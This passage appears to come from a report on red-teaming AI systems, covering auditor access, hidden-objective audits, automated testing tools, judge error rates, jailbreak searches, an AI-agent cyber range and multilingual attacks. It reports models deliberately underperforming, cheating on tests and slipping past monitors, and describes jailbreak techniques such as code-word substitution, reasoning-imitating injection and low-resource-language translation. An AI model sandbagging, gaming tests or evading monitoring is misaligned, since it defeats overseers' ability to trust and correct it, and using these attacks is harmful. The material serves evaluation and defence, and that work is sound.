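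Casper and colleagues respond with precautions from other fields. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. They could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. These are good answers to most of the objections, but an auditor working on the developer's servers could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal data. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

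Confidentiality can also be a reason to give evaluators more access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

### Experiments with hidden behaviors

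Researchers can test the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access then investigated the model without knowing what was hidden. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a method for getting around a model's secrecy by making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it may have learned to hide things only when speaking as the assistant.

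Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. Three of the four succeeded, and if they were a random sample of possible teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. Comparing individual teams is no more reliable, because if one team in four fails at random, it will be the team with the least access a quarter of the time. Differences in skill could also explain why some teams did better than others. All four teams investigated the same model, so the results may not hold for other models.

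Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many pieces of text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format.

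White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a tool that picks out concepts in the activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box methods.

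This is evidence against assuming that deeper access always reveals more, but it doesn't show that a chat window is enough. The successful black-box methods required control over the raw text the model receives, which ordinary chat products don't offer. The agent also often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same access. All the main results come from variants of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in which the researchers deliberately planted the behaviors. Behaviors that arise by accident may be harder to find.

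The ability to retrain a model may be more useful than the ability to look inside it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to work out which of several models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team could not tell reliably from the models' answers, partly because some models had learned to imitate a weaker one. Measurements of activations gave some correct warnings but also false alarms. Training each underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The sample was small, with only one team of investigators.

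### What outside evaluators receive

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators at the start of 2026 often had only black-box access, and developers decided how much access to give. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. They proposed three standard levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information.

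Some evaluators have since received much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' unedited reasoning and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

In September, leading developers promised to go further by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief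 executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

The terms of access can determine whether an evaluation reaches any conclusion. Apollo Research says OpenAI narrowed the scope of the four-month pilot that Apollo is conducting there. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect such behavior.

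Access can also shrink from one model to the next. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Five months earlier, the institute had found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5.

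## Tools and automated testing

The bank's red team can run only the tests that its software supports, whatever access the bank grants. The software limits a search through the inputs it can send, the attacks it can generate, the failures its judge can detect, and the records it keeps.

An automated testing tool can fail to find that an assistant pays false invoices sent as email attachments. The tool will never send such an invoice if it can send only typed messages, or if it can send attachments but all its attacks are role-play prompts. Even if the assistant pays a false invoice during a test, a judge that scans replies for abusive language will pass the polite confirmation. If the tool saves only a percentage and not the transcripts, nobody can find the payment later.

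### Fixed prompt sets and configurable frameworks

CSET surveyed 23 tools for red teaming and related evaluations. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target, while the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET found the tools through contacts among red-teamers, so they may not represent the whole market.

Some of the tools work like benchmarks. CSET's main example is NVIDIA's Garak, which focuses on prompts with abnormal formatting meant to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. Such tools are convenient, can run many tests at once, and may calculate the attack success rate automatically. But like other benchmarks, they don't adapt to the model's answers, and their prompts become outdated unless a developer keeps adding new attacks. CSET notes that many of the tools have no active developer.

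Inspect, made by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a framework for building tests. It provides a common interface to many kinds of AI system, but the team has to supply the test data and write the code for custom tests. The bank's team could use a framework like this to set up a mailbox, send it a false invoice and check whether money left the account. A team without a programmer may be limited to the threat models the developers built in, so the fraud specialist, who may know best what to try, may be unable to test those ideas.

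Fixed sets also stop being informative once models pass them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives robustness scores against known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, both scored 1.000, so the test can no longer be used to compare those two. On a set of stronger attacks, aimed at search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910.

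Old attacks are still useful for checking that a repaired weakness stays repaired. For this reason, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

### How judge errors change the success rate

In CSET's survey, more than half of the tools that could run tests used an AI model as a judge. AI judges work much faster than people and detect meaning better than keyword searches. However, CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in the tools' documentation, and no tool had built-in support for human scoring. Even if a judge's error rate is known in English, it may be higher in Vietnamese.

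In a hypothetical example, the bank's team makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 cause real failures. The judge catches 80% of the real failures but also flags 10% of the harmless answers.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The team reports an attack success rate of 17%, although the true rate is 10%. More than half of the answers it counts as failures are harmless. In general, if *t* is the true rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

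reported rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose the bank improves its safeguards and the true rate falls to 2%. The reported rate falls only to 11.4%, a drop of about a third when the real drop was 80%. Even with no failures, the judge would report 10%. For a very weak system, the judge underestimates the failure rate. If half of all attempts succeeded, it would report 45%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is one third.

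A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for the true rate:

*t* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the first run, this gives (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 10%, which is the true rate. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes. If the team believed that the judge flagged 8% of harmless answers instead of 10%, it would calculate a true rate of 12.5%, and if it believed 12%, it would calculate 7.4%. The error rates must also be measured on answers like those in the exercise, as the MLCommons benchmark illustrated.

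Reading all 170 flagged transcripts would remove the false alarms but would not recover the 20 missed failures, which are among the 830 answers that the judge passed. A random sample of 100 of those answers would contain two or three of the missed failures on average, which would alert the team to the problem but leave most of the missed failures unfound.

The team can make these checks only if the tool keeps a full log. CSET notes that logs of long automated runs can become too large to interpret, which is one reason many tools also produce summary statistics. These statistics make systems easy to compare, but they hide the variation between answers, and a reader can't verify them without the log.

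The example assumes that the judge misses failures at random. In practice it may miss the same kind every time, and then more attempts don't help. This is a particular danger if the judge resembles one of the system's own safeguards. OpenAI tested the monitoring system that blocks harmful GPT-5.6 answers on deliberately difficult cases, and it caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. If a red team used that system as its judge, any attack that got past the safeguard would also get past the judge, and the team would record it as harmless.

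### How automated red teaming works

Many automated red-teaming programs work in a loop. An attacking model proposes a message, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The program keeps the messages that scored best and produces variations of them. Some programs also train the attacking model to write messages like those that succeeded. The loop continues until the program succeeds or runs out of budget.

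An adaptive testing program offers much of the volume of a fixed prompt set and some of a human tester's ability to adapt. It can keep trying small changes that would bore a person, and many copies can run at once.

However, the program searches for high scores, which don't always indicate real failures. In the example above, the judge flagged 170 answers, 90 of them harmless. If the program makes ten variations of each message that produced those answers, 900 of its next 1,700 messages will be variations of false alarms. If false alarms are easier to produce than real failures, their share will grow with each round, and the program could finish with a high score even though many of the conversations it found are harmless.

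OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. When OpenAI used GPT-Red to test the GPT-5.6 models, the company improved the scoring in some scenarios, partly to make the judge harder to exploit. AI agents also exploit scoring in other kinds of test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples when AISI tested its ability to carry out cyber tasks.

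The search also depends on the prompts it starts with. A program that begins with role-play prompts and keeps the best ones will probably find better role-play prompts. It may never try a false invoice, even if the assistant would pay the first one it received. Rewarding unfamiliar attacks as well as successful ones can widen the search, but this requires a measure of unfamiliarity, which can also be wrong.

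An attacker model trained to discover its own strategies relies less on a catalogue of known attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red finds new strategies by practising repeatedly against a defending model, and that it is particularly strong at prompt injection. But in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red controlled only one message in each final attack. The tests therefore don't cover attacks that develop over several messages, such as a thief exchanging friendly emails with a customer for a week before sending a fraudulent invoice.

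A capable attacking model might also perform below its ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the model underperformed on safety research such as red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A team using such a model could wrongly conclude that a target is secure. The team could test the model by planting a weakness it should be able to find, but a model that detected the test might perform better on it than on the real task.

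### The search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used automated red teaming to search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the search took over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in NVIDIA A100 equivalents, or about a month on a thousand of those chips.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. An attacker had to get past all the safeguards over hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards working, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none.

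That 0% applies to one jailbreak. AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round. Some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

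Human and automated testing can be compared fairly only when both face the same defenses and have the same access. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning, and the labels that the classifiers gave their messages in real time, so they could often tell why an attempt failed. A criminal would have none of this information and might need far longer. The testers may also have used automated methods themselves. Their results therefore don't show that a few hours of human work beat 700,000 hours of computing.

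The case shows that a huge automated search can leave serious failures for others to find. Whatever OpenAI's search had found before each round, OpenAI had not blocked the jailbreaks that AISI then used. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month, using both human and automated methods. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but AISI still expected more jailbreaks to be found.

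OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it tries to make them slow and difficult to find rather than prove that there are none. By that standard, the most useful figure would be how long a skilled attacker without inside information needs to find one. Neither the 700,000 GPU-hours nor AISI's few hours measures this.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra itself refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the GPT-5.5 tests, this improvement may not extend to new kinds of attack.

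### AI agents in the Zero Energy network

In its survey, CSET doubted that generative AI had the creativity that good red teaming requires. An AISI test in November 2026 weakens that objection, at least for attacks on computer networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research.

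AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but planted none in this one. It told the AI agents to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance. It also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect ordinary use.

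| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A program limited to a catalogue of known attacks could not have done this.

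If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, it would have had a null result on a network that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised in every run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. Either way, the null result would have reflected the tool's limits rather than the network's security.

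Zero Energy also avoided most of the problems with judges. To succeed, an agent had to recover one particular piece of password data, not just write a persuasive report. Checking for that data is much easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. But this narrow criterion leaves out other harms, such as an agent copying research files without gaining administrative control.

The result suggests that AI agents found a route that the expert reviewers had missed, but a setup error helped them. AISI, quoted by Zorz, explains that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. AISI therefore describes them as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials.

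The runs therefore show that the agents could go from an unintended foothold to administrative control, but not that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

It is also unclear how much the reviewers missed. They had reviewed the network's design, and a network with a sound design can still have a misconfigured router. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Some of the weaknesses the agents used may have come from these departures from the design. Still, the router error shows that an attack on the working system can expose a mistake that a review on paper can miss.

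The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Zero Energy tested an AI model's ability to attack a network, whereas the bank wants to find failures in an AI product. But agents like these could help the bank test its payment software. AISI's staff tried something similar over two weeks, using several frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of AISI's research platform. They found and fixed several real problems.

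## Expertise of the testers

The bank's red team has a threat model, access to the assistant and software for attacking it, but its findings also depend on its members' expertise. Three kinds matter, and few people have all three.

- *Attack expertise* is knowing how to make an AI system misbehave, for example by spreading a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages.
- *Subject expertise* is knowledge of a field such as biology, law, medicine or, at the bank, financial crime.
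- *Knowledge of the setting* is familiarity with the place where people will use the system and with the people it could affect.

Testers have to think of an attack, carry it out, and recognize whether the answer is dangerous or wrong. Suppose a bank branch employee on the team knows that criminals pay students to pass stolen money through their accounts. She suggests testing whether the assistant would teach a student to avoid the bank's checks. It refuses when she asks directly, but an experienced jailbreaker gets an answer by presenting the request as a scene in a crime novel. An anti-money-laundering specialist then judges whether the advice would work.

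Either kind of expertise can help with either step. The specialist could have thought of the attack herself, and knowledge of the setting can help testers recognize harm. A list of a customer's recent card payments looks harmless to most testers, but someone who has worked with victims of domestic abuse would see that a violent ex-partner could use it to find the customer.

The expertise needed to attack a model isn't always technical. Shoemaker (2025) suggests in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* that literary scholars could work on red teams, because many attacks exploit the way a model handles language. Shoemaker argues for this but does not test it.

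### A successful jailbreak with a wrong answer

Suppose the jailbreaker works alone and knows nothing about money laundering. If the assistant gives him a confident two-page plan for avoiding the bank's checks, he can't tell whether it would work or get the student caught on the first day. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's blog post, distinguishes testing whether the safeguards work from testing what the model can do if someone gets past them, and the jailbreaker has done only the first.

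Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, as Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed questions with known answers, so they made models treat ordinary mathematics and biology questions as forbidden and then applied eight jailbreaks. For the questions that a jailbroken model did answer, they calculated the share of its original accuracy that it had lost:

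jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under one attack, in which another AI model kept rewriting the prompt, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, reduced accuracy only slightly. How often an attack got past the refusals had no clear relation to how accurate the answers were. A team that ranks jailbreaks only by success rate could therefore choose one that produces mostly wrong answers.

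Wrong answers can look convincing. One jailbroken model answered a question about drug shipments with detailed working, but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but checking instructions for growing a pathogen takes a biologist. Even a biologist can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the jailbreak made its answer worse, unless they can ask the same question of a version that doesn't refuse.

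These were older models, and the tax may differ on newer models and other subjects. The jailbreak that OpenAI tested on GPT-5.6 hardly reduced the model's ability to solve cybersecurity tasks. Testers therefore can't assume that a jailbroken answer is either right or wrong.

### How much attack skill varies

Attack expertise has no standard qualification, and according to *Red-teaming* most red-teamers learn by doing. A contest run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, in September 2025 gives some idea of how much their skill varies. It had 11 challenges over ten days, and Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the results in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. About 98% of the active contestants solved the first challenge, which was to make a chatbot reveal hidden data. Only 34% solved the last, which required several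 steps to get around access controls and extract private performance reviews.

The 98% is high partly because contestants counted as "active" only if they had solved at least one challenge. Among everyone who registered, 42% solved the first challenge and 15% solved the last. The 15% is low partly because it counts people who never tried the last challenge. Of the 170 active contestants who opened it, 44% solved it.

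Still, success on easy challenges was a poor predictor of success on the last one. Among the 93 active contestants who solved fewer than ten challenges, 46 opened the last one and one of them solved it. If the bank hires a tester because he can get past a simple chatbot restriction, it knows little about how he would do against several layers of safeguards.

The logs recorded contestants' solutions but not their occupations, so it is unclear what kind of training helped them. Persistence and free time may also have helped. The contest tested only part of a red team's work, because the organisers had already chosen the targets and defined success, and contestants did not have to decide whether an answer was harmful.

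### People against automated attacks

In 2024, experienced testers did much better than the automated attacks then in common use. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), testers worked from a list of 240 harmful requests and had up to 30 minutes for each attempt. Against three openly available defenses, they succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8% to 68%.

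Some of the testers' methods were simple. One defense made the model produce gibberish when certain words came up. A tester got around it by describing a virus without using the word, telling the model to call such things "bands", and using that term from then on.

The comparison favored the human testers because they could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had only one message. About 92% of the human testers' successful attacks used more than one message. Human testing also cost far more. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that people are better than automated attacks in general.

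Automated attacks do much better when someone adapts them to the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers tuned automated attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one contestant succeeded in every one.

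The 100% is for the contestants as a group. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. The search ran only once on each scenario, while many people tried independently. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would have helped the search considerably.

The automated attacks also relied on human expertise to succeed. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense, and edited the search program's instructions by hand. Against a defense called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied full details of its design. A team that ran the same kind of program with its default settings could have concluded that these defenses were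 strong.

### Subject experts and generalists

Most of the testers in the 2024 study had attacked at least three leading language models before their release, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. Li and colleagues also gave them 43 biosecurity questions to put to a model that had undergone training to remove such knowledge. The testers struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers lifted it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers' success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than on any of the general tests.

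The researchers suspect that attackers need experience in the field to recover such technical knowledge. They didn't test this, because no biologists attempted the same questions. The attempt to remove the knowledge may also have made the task harder for anyone.

An attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is better evidence for combining specialists. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in the product's software. The team first thought that other protections made the flaws unusable to attackers, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session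 and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The testers may have needed expertise in ordinary software to find the two flaws and expertise in jailbreaks to see that they were useful. The UK AI Security Institute likewise combined AI red-teamers with biosecurity experts when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, and it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Neither case had a comparison team of generalists with the same access and time, so neither shows how much the mix of specialists added.

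Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve in specialised fields, people will need more subject expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. When OpenAI chose testers for GPT-4, its priorities included natural science and cybersecurity, but for the image generator DALL-E 3 it looked more for experience with misinformation and bias.

### Disagreement about harm

Experts can disagree about whether an answer is harmful even when they agree on the facts. Suppose the bank's assistant advises a customer who is behind on her rent to take out a short-term, high-interest loan. A lawyer on the team might pass the answer because the loan is legal and the assistant stated the rate correctly. A debt adviser who has seen where such loans lead might call it one of the worst answers in the exercise. If the team records only a majority vote, readers won't learn that the people who knew most about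 debt objected.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers may also disagree with the developer that hired them about what counts as safe behavior. After an exercise, OpenAI checks whether each finding falls under an existing policy and, if so, whether it violates that policy. If no policy applies, OpenAI has to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The developer therefore has considerable influence over which findings count as failures.

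Agreement between testers is only weak evidence that their judgment is correct if they have similar backgrounds. Li and colleagues had a second person review each jailbreak that a tester considered fully successful, which helps catch mistakes. But all their testers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees. People with similar backgrounds might agree that an insult is mild when the group it targets would not.

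Two people may also disagree for reasons other than background, such as reading an instruction differently or one of them being tired. The raters in Google DeepMind's STAR study who disagreed about a story containing stereotypes may have differed over the rule, the story or both. To isolate the effect of background, a team could ask people from several backgrounds to label the same answers independently, with the same instructions. Even without such a study, the bank can keep each person's label and reasons alongside the final decision.

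### Whether AI can replace human expertise

The case for replacing human attackers with automated ones has become much stronger since 2025. OpenAI had earlier observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, has since produced an effective new kind of attack. The attack imitates the target's written reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as part of that reasoning. Other researchers independently found the same attack at about the same time.

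*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the model GPT-Red with people on scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026). Even GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it could submit only one attack and couldn't practise on the target.

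The 13% is consistent with the contestants' perfect score in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which counted a scenario as broken as soon as one person succeeded. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates. An average includes weak contestants as well as strong ones, so it doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with the best contestants.

GPT-Red also worked on problems that people had defined. In one test, OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. OpenAI set three objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red achieved all three, in part by posing as a trusted administrator, but it didn't have to identify which outcomes would harm the business. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. They also gave it less training on images,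 jailbreaks for harmful content, and attacks spread over a conversation. The testers in the 2024 study did well at that last kind of attack, so GPT-Red's results don't show that it would beat them at it.

AI models have subject knowledge too, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored above the expert baseline on a test of laboratory knowledge. But an automated attacker also needs a way to recognize success. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) that most automated methods use content-safety models as judges, so researchers haven't tested them on harms that those judges don't usually detect. Attack methods also may not transfer between fields. *RedCoder* (2025), a study of attacks on AI models that write code, found that methods designed for open conversation need adapting before they can expose security flaws in code.

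These limits may not last. Padmakumar and colleagues trained small models to attack without a ready-made judge, and the models improved even at goals outside their training. Knowledge of the setting may be harder to replace because much of it isn't written down. An AI attacker could learn from public sources that criminals recruit students to move money, but somebody would have to tell it about a new trick that staff at one bank branch noticed last week.

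The evidence supports using AI to carry out many attacks once people have defined the target and the harm. It is much weaker for letting AI decide what to look for or which answers are dangerous. The bank could let an AI attacker produce thousands of versions of a false invoice, freeing its fraud specialist and branch staff to propose new scenarios and check the results.

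## Languages and cultures

The bank's assistant also answers in Spanish and Vietnamese. If the fraud specialist and the branch staff test it only in English, the bank can't assume their results hold for the other two languages.

Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a handful, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Filters may also miss harmful text in languages that were rare in their training data. The Forum considers it unclear whether failures outside English come mainly from the models or from the filters around them, so it recommends testing the two separately. AI judges also make more mistakes in some languages.

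Finally, some harms exist only in a local context. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean rental system in which tenants pay the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. A tester unfamiliar with renting in Korea is unlikely to think of it.

### Translated, native and mixed-language attacks

Testers can attack a system in another language in several ways.

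- A *translated attack* starts as an English prompt. The request stays the same, so testers can compare languages directly. But they will find only harms that somebody thought of in English, and a bad translation can spoil the comparison.
- A *native attack* is one that a speaker of the language composes from scratch. It can draw on local slang, institutions and scams. Comparing languages is harder because the requests differ.
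- A *mixed-language attack* combines languages in one message, as many bilingual customers do anyway. It can expose filters that learned from text in one language at a time.
- A *transliterated attack* writes a language in a different script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. The model can often still read it, but a filter that matches particular words may not recognize them.

An attacker can also hide any of these in an email. If the bank screens incoming mail for suspicious instructions in English, it could miss the same instructions in Vietnamese. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to vary fluency as well as language and culture, since real attackers may write a language badly.

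### Low-resource languages in 2023

Low-resource languages, such as Zulu, have little digital text for training. In 2023, translating a harmful request into such a language alone often got it past GPT-4's safeguards. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English. Human annotators judged whether each answer engaged with the request.

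GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. That is a fair measure of the risk, because an attacker can try all four, but the English figure is based on only one attempt per request. The combined figure for four high-resource languages was only 11%, so the extra attempts explain little of the difference.

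Safeguards were not always weakest in the languages with the least data. Attacks succeeded 29% of the time in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, less often than in Zulu, because about two thirds of the answers for each of the two languages were unclear. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request, since a model that barely understands a language can't give much criminal advice in it.

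*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a dataset of 315 harmful English prompts that translators put into nine other languages. Of the 315 prompts, 300 came from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they too found that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages.

### A less regular pattern in newer models

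Newer models don't always fail more often in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran each MultiJail prompt ten times on each of 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Depending on the configuration, the models failed on between 2.3% and 28.1% of attempts. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations failed most often in English. The Grok models failed on 22.0% of attempts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

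Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers, too few to explain the gap. However, the 22 configurations represent only a few models at different settings, including all 16 Grok configurations and four settings of one DeepSeek model. A second dataset gave the same result for 22 of 53 configurations, but fewer of these were Grok and more were GPT.

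Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translated prompts and found notable problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A judge could count a helpful answer to that harmless question as a failure. Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps between languages for individual prompts. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but severe errors caused some of the largest ones.

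Choi and colleagues used AI models to draft separate attacks for each of ten countries, in one main language per country. Two native speakers per country chose which of the underlying requests to keep. Across ten leading models, the average attack success rate ranged from 34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. The rate varied far more between models than between countries, from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

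In this test, Grok 4.20 was much safer in American English, at 3.1%, than in European Spanish, at 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for earlier Grok models. The two results are compatible because the models and prompts differed, but a team can't use either result to predict which language will be weakest in its own system. The attacks also differed from country to country, so the gap between the United States and the Emirates may come from their content rather than the language.

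Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Several had low attack success rates because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. The French model CroissantLLM had a rate of 8.0%, but it scored near chance on a test of general language ability. Testers should record refusals and confused answers separately, because a later version with better language ability could be more dangerous.

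A model can make cultural mistakes even when no one is attacking it. In France, chrysanthemums symbolize death, so a model should warn a user who plans to give them as a thank-you present. The ten leading models recognized such problems 83.2% of the time when a short question centred on the problem, but 49.9% of the time when it was a small detail in a longer request. Testers who ask only the short questions would overestimate how well a model handles local customs in ordinary use.

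### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

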